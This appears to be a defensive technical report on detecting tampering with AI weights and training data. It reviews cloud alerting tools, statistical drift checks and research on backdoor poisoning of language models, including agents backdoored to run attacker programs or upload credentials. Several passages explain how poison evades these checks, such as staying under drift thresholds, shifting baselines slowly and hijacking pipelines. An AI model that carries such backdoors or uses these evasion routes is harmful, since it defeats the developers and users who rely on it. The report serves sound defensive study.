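For model integrity, overwrites should arguably rank above deletions in severity, not below them. If someone deletes the weights, the server fails to load them and the developer finds out quickly. If someone overwrites them with a working substitute, the service keeps running with the wrong model. A team that pages its staff only for high-severity findings would not be paged for the overwrite, which is the more dangerous of the two.

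AWS advises customers who get the write finding to audit the bucket for malicious or unauthorised data written by the request. For finished weights this is easy, because the developer can compare the file's hash with the saved reference and restore the earlier version if they differ. If a dataset is supposed to grow, legitimate additions also change its hash, so somebody has to examine the new records.

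### Alerts made for AI data

Palo Alto Networks, a security company, sells a detector specifically for AI datasets. The company's *Unusual AI dataset modification* describes an alert for when a cloud identity modifies an AI dataset, where the attacker's presumed goal is to poison the data. The detector uses audit logs from AWS, Azure or Google Cloud and can raise an alert after a single event.

The alert has a 30-day training period and a 14-day activation period, so it can probably start to fire after two weeks of data, with a baseline that covers up to a month. Its severity is low, and falls to informational if the change comes from an internal IP address. The lower severity reduces noise from employees, but it also applies to an intruder who has taken over an employee's computer. Investigators are instructed to examine the changed datasets, work out which models they affected and look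 for other unusual activity by the same identity.

Palo Alto Networks' companion alert for downloads, *Suspicious AI Dataset Download*, is also low severity, but rises to medium the first time an identity downloads a dataset. The modification alert has no such increase, so a first-time download can be rated more severe than an edit.

Google Cloud's nearest equivalent is Event Threat Detection, part of the paid Premium tier of its security service. As of August 2026, Google Cloud's *Overview of Event Threat Detection* listed no default rule for unusual writes to stored objects. The low-severity rule "New AI API Method" uses logs of administrative actions. According to Google Cloud's *Persistence*, it fires when an account does something in an AI service for the first time, or for the first time in a while. Another rule, rated high severity, fires when a service account (an account that software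 uses) becomes active in an AI service after more than 180 idle days.

Two of the AI rules use logs of data access. They look for unusual chains in which one account acts on behalf of another. This could reveal some stolen credentials, but not an engineer's account that writes directly. An October 2026 list from Google Cloud has the same general AI rules, and most of its other entries concern AI agents. Customers can write their own rules, or export the logs to a database and query them there.

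On Azure, Microsoft Defender for Storage compares activity with a learned baseline. The 2024 version of Microsoft's *Alerts for Azure Storage* lists an alert for unusual deletions, rated high or medium, but no general alert for unusual writes. The later summary in Microsoft's *List of security threats and security alerts* has categories for deletion, data theft and unusual access, but none for writes.

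An intruder on Azure could still trigger the alerts for an unfamiliar location or application. The alert whose description comes closest to tampering covers shared access signatures, tokens that grant access to storage without a login. It fires when somebody outside the customer's network uses an overly permissive token for operations it isn't normally used for. In 2024 the alert was in preview and rated medium severity.

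Both AWS and Microsoft have since added alerts for AI services, but these mostly cover how people use a model. AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* describes three findings, all low severity: unusual calls to a model, calls that run up costs, and prompts that try to override the model's instructions. None covers changes to weights or training data.

Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* describes one alert that relates more closely to integrity than the others. This high-severity alert warns of a corrupted application, model or data source when a model's answer contains a known phishing link, but it would miss a sabotaged model that did anything subtler.

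| Detector | Alert for an unusual write? | Closest alert and default severity |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon GuardDuty S3 Protection | Yes | Anomalous write, medium |
| CloudTrail Insights | Only if the number of calls changes sharply | Unusual call rate, no severity |
| Palo Alto Networks | Yes, for AI datasets | Unusual dataset modification, low |
| Google Event Threat Detection | Not among the default rules | New AI API method, low |
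| Microsoft Defender for Storage | No general alert | Unusual application, high or medium |

### Ten thousand false alerts for nine true ones

Some arithmetic helps explain the low severities. Suppose a provider's detector examines 10 million writes a day, of which 10 are malicious. If it catches 90% of the malicious writes and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it will flag about 9 malicious writes and 10,000 harmless ones each day.

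The detector flags 9 of the 10 malicious writes and about 10,000 of the 9,999,990 harmless ones (0.1%), so only about one in 1,100 alerts is real. If an analyst needed five minutes for each alert, the provider would need more than 100 people working eight-hour days to clear them.

If M of N writes are malicious, and a detector has detection rate d and false-positive rate f, the share of its alerts that are real is dM / (dM + f(N − M)). When malicious writes are this rare, f affects that share far more than d does. Raising d to 100% would add one true alert a day and leave the number of false alerts unchanged.

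| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 9 | 0.009% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| One in a million | 10 | 9 | 47% |

For half of all alerts to be real, false alerts would have to fall to 9 a day, a rate of 0.9 in a million. Raising the alert threshold enough to achieve this would also lower the detection rate.

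Everyday work generates many events that look strange. Vela, Steele and colleagues at Microsoft found that the storage alert its customers see most often is "Unusual application accessed a storage account", which occurred an average of 1,300 times a month across industries. Its share of alerts ranged from 22% in the software industry to 42% in healthcare. They attribute it partly to automation, third-party tools and custom scripts, and partly to attackers, but don't estimate how many of the alerts were real attacks. Alerts for unusual locations were also near the top, and remote work and global teams explain some of those.

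Combining signals can improve the odds that an alert is real. If two detectors each have a 0.1% false-positive rate and their mistakes are independent, both will flag only one in a million harmless writes. Requiring both would reduce the false alerts in the example to 10 a day and the true ones to about 8. But the mistakes usually aren't independent. For example, an engineer who travels abroad with a new laptop changes location, network and software at once.

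Grouping similar alerts also helps. If a pipeline gets new upload software, all of its writes may look unusual on the same day, and an analyst would rather have one alert than 50,000. Palo Alto's dataset alert has a five-day deduplication period for this purpose. But analysts could miss a real attack that comes soon after a harmless alert and is grouped with it.

The best improvement may come from monitoring fewer writes. Suppose the developer keeps finished weights in a separate bucket that receives 50 writes a day. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would raise about 18 false alerts a year. If one write a year were malicious, about one alert in 20 would be real, and staff could check each alert in minutes by comparing hashes. The developer could also drop the learned baseline and flag every write to that bucket that doesn't come from the release job.

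### Documented tampering

The figure of 10 malicious writes a day is an assumption, and there is little public evidence to support a better estimate. *Exposing hidden threats across the AI development lifecycle in the cloud* (Kestenberg, 2025) describes attackers who poison training data in cloud storage, replace a model in a registry with a malicious one, or alter the scripts that prepare data, but it presents these as scenarios and names no victim.

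In his interview, Maruseac mentioned interns who tampered with other interns' checkpoints. Such tampering is hard to detect from access logs, because an insider working from the office network with the usual tools looks much like a colleague doing normal work. A detector that discounts internal addresses would rank these writes as even less suspicious.

### Writes that look normal

A hijacked pipeline is the hardest case to detect. If an attacker changes the script that prepares training data, the next batch arrives from the same account, network and software as every other batch, at the usual time. Kestenberg adds that pipelines often run with elevated permissions. The log could still record the change to the script, so the developer needs to monitor the code and the pipeline's settings as well as the bucket.

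According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage*, a program can attach up to four custom entries to a request, such as a job name or a ticket number, and Google copies them into the log. A monitor could check each write against the list of jobs that were supposed to run. This would expose an intruder who uses a stolen account and has no valid job name, but it would miss a hijacked pipeline, which would attach the right name automatically.

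The poisoned delivery in the running example has the same advantage, because the supplier's account uploads the batch on schedule and the 250 harmful documents don't change any feature that GuardDuty uses. The faulty GPU doesn't show up in the access log either, because the training job saves the damaged checkpoint exactly as it saves a good one.

A single small write is also easy to miss. GuardDuty's documented check for unusual volumes counts three kinds of read request over 24 hours but no writes, because it is meant to catch data theft. Checks for unusual identities or locations can flag a single write, but an attacker who uses a familiar identity and location can replace one file in a dataset without affecting any count.

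### Baselines that include the attacker

If an intruder was already writing to the bucket every day during the 30 days of training, the baseline will include those writes as normal behaviour. They would count as frequent on GuardDuty's scale.

An intruder can also shift a moving baseline by increasing writes gradually. Suppose a detector alerts when daily writes exceed twice the average of the previous seven days, and the intruder increases the volume by 10% a day. Each day's total is about 1.4 times the average, so the alert never fires, even though the volume is 17 times higher after 30 days. Comparing each day with an older, fixed baseline would catch this, but would also produce more false alerts as the developer's own work grew.

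Short baselines have trouble with rare but legitimate events too. A supplier's monthly delivery can look like a surge every time because the previous delivery falls outside a seven-day window. Staff who dismiss the same alert each month may eventually dismiss a real one.

AI development creates many new projects with no access history, since a team may set up a new bucket and account for each experiment. A detector can hold back alerts until it has enough data, which leaves the project unprotected in its first weeks, or it can treat everything as new, which leads staff to ignore alerts. Microsoft's alert for sensitive data in a model's answers takes the first approach and doesn't fire for new resources "for a certain period of time". GuardDuty is closer to the second, since AWS gives an identity with no previous history as an example of unusual behaviour.

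### Logs that don't exist

By default, CloudTrail doesn't log data events, and Google Cloud doesn't log the creation or deletion of objects. A Palo Alto detector that relies on a customer's audit logs would therefore have no record of an overwritten weights file unless the customer had turned on this logging.

GuardDuty avoids this problem because it has its own supply of events, but the customer has to enable S3 Protection in each region. If a developer copies weights to a second region and forgets to enable it there, GuardDuty won't monitor that copy. It also ignores requests from unauthenticated users, so it wouldn't flag an anonymous write to a bucket accidentally opened to the public. However, it can raise a high-severity finding when somebody opens the bucket.

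Even with full logging, Google's audit logs omit changes that its automatic lifecycle rules make, such as deleting old files on a schedule. An intruder could edit a rule to delete the good versions of a model. The log would record the edit, which is an administrative action, but not the deletions.

An intruder with enough permissions may turn logging off. GuardDuty reports a finding when somebody disables S3's server access logs, a separate record of requests. AWS describes disabling logs as a technique for evading detection, yet rates the finding as low severity. Google's logs of administrative actions are safer in this respect because customers can't disable them.

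Microsoft says alerts from the older version of Defender for Storage typically arrive one to two hours after the event. A server that restarts during that time could load an intruder's weights before anyone receives the alert, unless it checks the weights' signature first.

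## Statistical checks on the contents of datasets

The supplier's poisoned delivery looks ordinary in an access log, so software can detect the 250 harmful documents only by reading them. A provider needs the customer's permission to do this, which customers usually give by turning on a managed data service and choosing which files it reads.

### Rules for individual records

The simplest check is a rule that the data must satisfy. AWS Glue Data Quality, a service for checking tables, has more than 25 types of rule. For example, `IsComplete "passenger_count"` fails if any row lacks a passenger count. Glue outputs the percentage of rules that passed. According to AWS, a check that runs inside a data-loading pipeline can also identify the failing records, so the pipeline can hold them back.

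Software can also propose the rules. Model Monitor, part of SageMaker, derives rules for each column from a trusted dataset. AWS's *Schema for Constraints (constraints.json file)* lists what they cover: the column's type, the share of values present, whether numbers can be negative and, for text columns with few distinct values, which values occur. A later dataset breaks these rules if, for example, a column is missing or too many values have the wrong type.

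Rules like these catch failed exports and shifted columns, but they go out of date. AWS's *Anomaly detection in Amazon Glue Data Quality* gives the example of a retailer whose rule requires daily sales to exceed $1 million. Sales later pass $2 million, and then a pipeline silently stops loading data from some stores. Recorded sales fall by 25% but stay well above $1 million, so the rule keeps passing.

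Statistical checks are also of little use for a language model's training text, because each document is a single string and a poisoned string is as valid as any other. Glue can't evaluate nested or list-type data, so a developer who stores conversations as lists of messages has to flatten them first.

### Duplicates

The NSA and its partners warn that unintended duplicates can cause overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. Exact copies are easy to find because they have the same hash, while near-duplicates are harder, since a single extra space changes the hash completely.

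A common method for finding near-duplicates splits each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words and measures what fraction of their distinct runs two documents share. Two 100-word documents that differ by one word in the middle have 96 runs each. They share 91 of the 101 distinct runs, a similarity of about 90%. A collection of 100 million documents has about 5 quadrillion pairs, so the software computes a short signature for each document and compares only those whose signatures partly match.

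This would catch an attacker who pasted one poisoned document 250 times with small edits, but not one who wrote 250 different documents.

Repetition can also be evidence that a record is trustworthy. For data collected from the web, the NSA and its partners suggest trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, because an attacker would have to poison all of them. A developer using this test has to count the copies before removing duplicates.

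### Comparing a new batch with a reference

A batch of valid, unique records can still differ statistically from earlier batches. To detect this, software compares the distribution of a feature, such as document length, in the new batch with its distribution in a reference dataset.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic uses running totals. For every value x, it takes the share of records at or below x in each batch, F_new(x) and F_ref(x), and finds the largest gap:

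D = max |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|

The population stability index (PSI) sorts records into bands instead. If a band holds a share n of the new batch and r of the reference, the PSI is the sum over all bands of:

(n − r) × ln(n / r)

Suppose the supplier's latest delivery has more short documents than usual.

| Document length | Reference | New batch | Gap in running totals | PSI term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
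| Under 200 words | 20% | 32% | 0.12 | 0.056 |
| 200 to 499 words | 30% | 30% | 0.12 | 0 |
| 500 to 999 words | 30% | 23% | 0.05 | 0.019 |
| 1,000 words or more | 20% | 15% | 0 | 0.014 |

The KS statistic is 0.12, or slightly more if the software uses exact lengths instead of bands. The PSI is 0.089. (If a band is empty in one batch, the PSI is infinite, so tools usually substitute a small number for zero.)

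Google Cloud uses two other distances, according to its *ThresholdConfig* page. For categorical data, such as language or country, it uses the largest change in any one category's share. For numerical data, it uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each batch's distribution with the average of the two and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The divergence in the example is about 0.016.

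By default, SageMaker Model Monitor reports a violation when the KS distance exceeds 0.1, so it would flag this delivery. A common convention treats a PSI below 0.1 as no meaningful change, so a team that followed it would do nothing. Google's default threshold is 0.3, and the delivery falls far below it. Whether anyone is alerted to the shift therefore depends on which tool the developer chose and whether somebody changed its defaults.

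### What the threshold should be

Two batches from the same source always differ a little by chance, and small batches differ more. For two such batches of n and m records, the KS statistic exceeds 1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m)) about 5% of the time.

| Records in each batch | Gap that chance alone exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0019 |

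A threshold of 0.1 would produce a false alert in more than half of comparisons between batches of 100 records, but in fewer than one in 10,000 comparisons between batches of 1,000. AWS offers a "robust" version of its distance measure that accounts for this in small samples.

Large batches have the opposite problem. With a million records on each side, a gap of 0.002 is statistically significant, and almost any real delivery will differ from the last by that much. A team with large datasets has to decide how big a shift an analyst should investigate, which statistics can't determine. Thresholds vary widely, and sample code in Google Cloud's *Run monitoring jobs* uses 0.001 and 0.002 for the same kinds of distance that have a default threshold of 0.3.

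Checking more columns produces more false alerts. If each of 200 columns has a 5% chance of a false alert, a batch with no real drift will produce ten on average. AWS publishes one monitoring template that alerts only when more than 30% of columns have drifted, and another that alerts at 5% or when a column the customer marked as critical drifts.

None of this adjustment helps much against a small amount of poison. If a fraction e of a batch is poisoned and the rest matches the reference, then at every value x:

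F_new(x) − F_ref(x) = e × (F_poison(x) − F_ref(x))

The bracket can't be larger than 1, so the KS distance can't be larger than e, the poisoned fraction of the batch. An attacker who keeps that fraction below 10% can't trigger SageMaker's default alert, however strange the poisoned records are. If the supplier's delivery holds a million documents, 250 poisoned ones can move the distance by at most 0.00025, about an eighth of the distance that chance produces.

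### What AWS and Google offer

SageMaker Model Monitor has been closed to new customers since 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change*. Existing customers can keep using it, but AWS plans no new features. AWS now directs customers to open-source templates that run in their own accounts and use Evidently AI, a monitoring library, to compute the PSI and KS statistic for every column. Google is moving its Vertex AI products, including its monitoring service, into a platform called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

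| Tool | Documented input | Main checks | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SageMaker Model Monitor | CSV and flat JSON | Column constraints, KS distance | Existing customers only |
| AWS templates with Evidently AI | Inputs and predictions of deployed models | PSI and KS for each column | Open source, run by the customer |
| AWS Glue Data Quality | Tables in S3, Redshift and other stores | Rules, unusual changes over time | Available; anomaly detection reached catalogued tables in July 2026 |
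| Google Model Monitoring v1 | Requests to a deployed tabular model | Distance from training data or past requests | Generally available |
| Google Model Monitoring v2 | CSV files, BigQuery tables, request logs | The same, plus changes in each column's influence | Preview |
| TensorFlow Data Validation | Training and serving data | Schema, drift, training–serving differences | Open source |

Most of these tools share components. AWS's *Create a Baseline* shows that Model Monitor uses Deequ, an open-source data-checking library that Glue also builds on. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* explains that Google's v1 service computes its distances with TensorFlow Data Validation.

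These tools are also all meant to help with models that use tables of data to predict things such as a customer's likely spending. Apart from Glue and TensorFlow Data Validation, they mainly compare a deployed model's inputs with its training data, not a new delivery of training data with the previous one. AWS's templates for language models score the model's answers for qualities such as safety and relevance.

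A developer can apply statistical checks to text by first computing columns such as each document's length, language and share of unusual characters. AWS Glue can then track statistics for these columns over time, including the mean, standard deviation and number of distinct values, according to AWS's *DetectAnomalies*. But an attacker whose documents match ordinary ones in length, language and characters won't noticeably change these statistics.

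### Looking for odd documents

A few bad records among many good ones have little effect on batch statistics, so another approach scores each document separately. One such score is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely next words. A trigger made of random characters should raise a document's perplexity.

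*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a filter on poison hidden in benchmarks and in training data advertised as improving benchmark scores. The filter scored each input with GPT-2, an older language model, and used a threshold set to flag at most 5% of clean examples. It caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples for MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and none in two other tasks, where the trigger was a meaning instead of a fixed string. Flagging 5% of examples at random would have caught about 5% of the poisoned ones.

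The filter did worse than chance because the poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text. In a tweet sentiment task, the median perplexity was 59 for poisoned inputs and 233 for clean ones. A defender could have done well by flagging the inputs with the lowest perplexity instead. But the defender would have to know in advance which way the attacker's text differs, and fluent writing stands out among tweets because they are so irregular.

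A broader search can use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so software can flag documents whose embeddings are far from their nearest neighbours. Another technique, the isolation forest, repeatedly splits the collection at random and flags the documents that end up alone after few splits. Both techniques find documents on unusual subjects, but a collection scraped from the web contains huge numbers of these, and nearly all are harmless.

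### Looking inside a trained model

A model may give similar answers for poisoned and clean records but compute them differently. Activation methods are designed to detect this difference in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, runs every record through it and saves the activations from one layer, so the check takes at least as much compute as a training run.

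Spectral signatures look for the direction in which the activations vary most. If a_i is the list of activations for record i, the software subtracts the average list, finds the direction v of greatest variation and gives the record this score:

s_i = ((a_i − average) · v)²

Suppose nine clean records sit at 0 along the direction v and one poisoned record sits at 10. Their average is 1. Each record's score is its squared distance from that average, so each clean record scores 1 and the poisoned one scores 81. The defender removes the records with the highest scores.

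The calculation works only if the poison determines v. A poisoned fraction e at a distance d from the clean records adds e × (1 − e) × d² to the variance in its direction. If clean records have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and the poison is 10 away, 10% poison adds 9 to a natural variance of 1, which is enough to determine v. At the same distance, the 250 documents among 100 million add only 0.00025, so v will almost certainly point in another direction.

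Activation clustering compresses the activations to a few dimensions, typically about ten, sorts the records into two groups, and treats the smaller group as suspect. The usual algorithm, k-means, always returns the requested two groups, even when every record is clean. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which applies both methods to medical images, therefore adds a guard against reporting a spurious group. The guard reduces false positives on clean data but doesn't eliminate them.

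Both methods date from 2018. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) traces spectral signatures to work on image classifiers with backdoors. Those results are a poor guide to language models because an image classifier's training data is sorted by label, so the defender can examine one label at a time, whereas most text for language models has no labels.

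Improta tested the methods on three small models that write code from descriptions. She replaced secure code with working but insecure code in up to 20% of the roughly 1,200 training samples. She left the descriptions unchanged and added no trigger. With 5% of the samples poisoned, spectral signatures found 28% of the poisoned samples on the best model and 8% to 10% on the other two. The method also flagged 10% of a clean dataset, so on those two models it did no better than picking samples at random.

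Activation clustering was erratic. On the same model and clean data, one version flagged about 1% of samples and another flagged 61%. A code scanner, which looks for known insecure patterns and needs no model, did better than either method. At a 5% poisoning rate, it found 35 of the 60 poisoned samples and raised 80 false alarms. The scanner works because insecure code has recognisable flaws, but most other kinds of harmful text have no equivalent list of patterns.

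Clustering seems to detect poison much better when the poison has a trigger. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested defences on question-answering data for fine-tuning Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They poisoned 10% of each dataset so that a trigger, such as a rare word or a biblical writing style, made the model add a malicious link to its answer. CUBE, which clusters the model's internal representations, found 98% to 100% of the poison. However, it also discarded an average of 27% of the records in datasets with no poison.

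Their own method uses gradients, the changes to the weights that training on a single record would cause. A clean record mostly pushes the weights in a few directions. Zhao and colleagues argue that a poisoned record spreads its push more widely, because it has to teach the normal answer and the trigger at once. They take the 16 strongest directions, let p_j be the share of direction j, and compute how evenly the push is spread:

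H = −(sum of p_j × ln p_j) / ln 16

H is near 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 directions are equal. The software plots the scores of all records and puts the threshold in the valley between the clean and poisoned peaks. It found every poisoned record, even when the attacker knew the method and padded the records to disguise them. In unpoisoned datasets, it kept 97% of clean records.

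| Method and test | Poisoned records found | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, code without a trigger, 5% poison | 8–28% | 5–14% |
| Code scanner, same data | 58% | 30% |
| CUBE, questions with a trigger, 10% poison | 98–100% | 19–55% |
| GradSentry, same data | 100% | 54–100% |

The lowest share of poison that Zhao and colleagues tested was 1%, 4,000 times the share in the running example. Even if GradSentry found all 250 poisoned documents, discarding 3% of the clean ones would produce nearly 3 million false flags, or about 11,000 for each poisoned document. At 20 to 50 milliseconds a record, one GPU would take between 23 and 58 days to score the whole collection, and longer if the documents are longer than the short questions in the test. Zhao and colleagues also limit their findings to fine-tuning and leave initial training for further research.

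Some poisoned datasets contain no odd records for statistical checks to find. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built instruction data that gave models a hidden preference for a chosen country or person. None of the filters they tried removed the effect, including clustering, spectral signatures and isolation forests on embeddings. Their datasets were entirely poisoned by default, which is a hard test for methods that need a clean majority for comparison, but a realistic one for a developer who buys a whole dataset from one source.

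### Drift or attack

If a check finds a change, somebody has to decide whether it is malicious. In their May 2025 guidance, the NSA, CISA and their partners say that, as a rule of thumb, gradual change is more likely to be data drift, while change that is "abrupt and dramatic in one or more dimensions" is more likely to be an attack. They reason that attackers often want to affect a model quickly and significantly.

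The rule helps staff decide what to investigate first. If a third of Monday's delivery is in a language that the supplier has never sent before, staff can search the logs for what changed since the last delivery. They can't narrow the search this way for a slow change, because it has no single date. The rule also suits attacks that need to alter a large share of the data, such as an attempt to reduce a model's overall performance.

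An abrupt change is weak evidence of an attack because, as with unusual writes, harmless cases probably far outnumber attacks. The agencies' examples of drift include a data pipeline that switches from miles to kilometres, which would raise every recorded distance by 61% overnight. Software updates, new suppliers and company mergers can cause equally sudden changes.

Treating gradual change as harmless is the greater danger, because an attacker can slowly shift a moving baseline for data, just as for access patterns. Google's sample code for scheduled monitoring compares each day's data with the day before, and its Feature Store compares consecutive snapshots, according to Google Cloud's *Monitor features*. If an attacker raises the poisoned share of a data stream by one percentage point a day, the KS distance between consecutive days never exceeds 0.01, yet after 30 days 30% of the data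 is poisoned. Even an attack that causes an alert can shift the baseline, because Glue treats an anomalous value as normal in later runs unless somebody explicitly excludes it.

A fixed reference would reveal the slow attack, but the team has to update it as innocent drift accumulates. If drift adds 0.005 a week, the total passes 0.1 after about 20 weeks. Somebody should check what changed before each update, or the attacker's data will become part of the new reference.

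The poisoned delivery in the running example defeats the rule in a simpler way, because it causes no change, gradual or abrupt, that the statistics can measure. The agencies acknowledge the difficulty, calling the filtering of web-scale data a best-effort endeavour for which it is currently impractical to prescribe precise methods.

Comparing smaller parts of a dataset can help. If all 250 documents came from one website that supplied 1,000 documents, they would make up a quarter of that website's documents, and the KS distance for that website alone could reach 0.25. A team could compare each website with its own history, but this would mean many more comparisons and false alerts. An attacker who spread the documents over 250 websites would leave only one in each.

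## Why poisoned training data is hard to detect

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs barely grows with the size of the training dataset. The 250 documents in the running example come from its experiments. Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data, which implied that its size partly protected a large dataset. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the developer's 100 million documents would have to write and hide 100,000 of them.

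### The 250-document experiments

Souly and colleagues trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They gave each model about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, following a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The largest model's dataset therefore had 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount, so the smallest dataset had 6 billion tokens.

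The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. Each document opened with a passage of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

Researchers tested each model by having it continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of the results. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

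The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor worked about equally well even though the poisoned share fell by a factor of more than 20. A larger model reads more clean text, which could dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example, so the two effects may offset each other. Clean text also probably does little to undo the backdoor, because it doesn't contain the trigger.

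Souly and colleagues then tried a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poisoned share of the data between 0.1% and 5%. Again, the number of poisoned samples the model had seen mattered far more than the share.

Fine-tuning gave the same result. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The backdoored Llama models still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger and scored about as well on standard benchmarks as cleanly tuned models, so ordinary testing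 would not have exposed them.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, whether more complex behaviour needs more poison, or which defences work. In the German experiment, at least 1,700 further steps of clean training slowly weakened the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that making a model output gibberish is very different from making it steal data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models.

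The experiments also don't show that an attacker could hide these particular documents. A large part of each one is random tokens, so a perplexity filter would probably remove most of the documents.

### Tests of harder backdoors in 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor more useful to an attacker, which made an AI agent download and run a program from the attacker's web address. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used clean data to turn each one into an agent that types commands into a computer. The backdoor survived this later training.

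In one study, the most effective poisoned documents were ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change, that mentioned the malicious command as routine practice. The roughly 500,000 poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the training tokens. When the trigger was a certain kind of file path, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a string of rare characters.

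Hu and colleagues also ran five experiments with 250 documents, and the backdoor never fired. With 2,500 documents, it fired on at most 1.4% of prompts in the main test.

Part of the gap may come from document length. By Hu and colleagues' figures, their poisoned documents averaged about 200 tokens, while Souly and colleagues' averaged 1,680. But 2,500 of the short documents contain about as many tokens as 250 of the long ones, and the short ones still produced only a faint backdoor. More likely, the number of poisoned documents needed depends on the behaviour being implanted. Hu and colleagues ran each small-dose experiment only once, so their results can't show whether that number stays constant as models grow.

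For fine-tuning, there is better evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent 161 times with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. The backdoor made the agent upload the user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. The agent never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up nearly half of the data.

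| Backdoor | Stage poisoned | Poisoned items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Initial training | 100 | Failed |
| Gibberish after a trigger | Initial training | 250 | Worked at every model size |
| Agent runs attacker's program | Initial training | 250 | Never fired |
| Agent runs attacker's program | Initial training | 2,500 | Fired on 0–1.4% of prompts |
| Agent runs attacker's program | Initial training | About 500,000 | Fired on 2–93% of prompts |
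| Agent uploads credentials | Fine-tuning | Under 750 | Never took hold |
| Agent uploads credentials | Fine-tuning | From about 1,000 | Often took hold |

The evidence conflicts on whether larger models are easier to poison. In Hu and colleagues' tests with the file-path trigger, the backdoor fired on 13% of prompts for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the reverse for a poison without a trigger, which taught models to prefer one company over its rival. After clean fine-tuning, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect and a 1.3-billion-parameter model kept less than 15%. One possible reason for the difference is that clean fine-tuning includes many ordinary questions but never the secret trigger.

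For sabotage, the share of poisoned data does matter. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that when a fraction ε of the training data was corrupt, models became worse at predicting clean text by an amount roughly proportional to a power of ε. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore has to corrupt a substantial share of its data, which batch tests are much more likely to detect.

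### 250 documents among 100 million

Suppose the developer counts the documents that have some suspicious-looking feature, such as a command that downloads a program, and that 0.1% of clean documents have it. In 100 million clean documents, the expected count is 100,000. If the documents are independent of one another, the standard deviation of the count is:

√(100,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 316

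If all 250 poisoned documents have the feature, they raise the count by 250, or 0.8 standard deviations. A team might investigate any count more than three standard deviations above the expected value. A clean dataset would exceed that threshold 0.13% of the time and the poisoned one 1.4% of the time, so the team would almost certainly miss the poison.

Detection is harder in practice because pages from the same website tend to share features, which makes the count vary by more than 316. The developer also has to estimate the 0.1% from earlier data, which adds error.

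| Share of clean documents with the feature | Expected count in 100 million | Standard deviation | Effect of 250 documents, in standard deviations | Same effect within one delivery of a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 995 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 316 | 0.8 | 7.9 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 100 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 32 | 7.9 | 79 |

The last column overstates how easily a developer could detect poison by testing each supplier's delivery separately, because the formula assumes that every delivery is a random sample of the same text. Under that assumption, 250 poisoned documents in a delivery of a million move a 0.1% feature by 7.9 standard deviations. But a supplier that crawled a slightly different mix of websites this month could easily raise the count of such a feature from 1,000 to 1,250 without any poisoning. The developer would have to set a threshold that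 tolerates changes of that size, so the test would miss the poison.

If the feature never occurs in clean data, a single document containing it stands out. A developer who knew the trigger could quickly find all 250 documents by searching for it.

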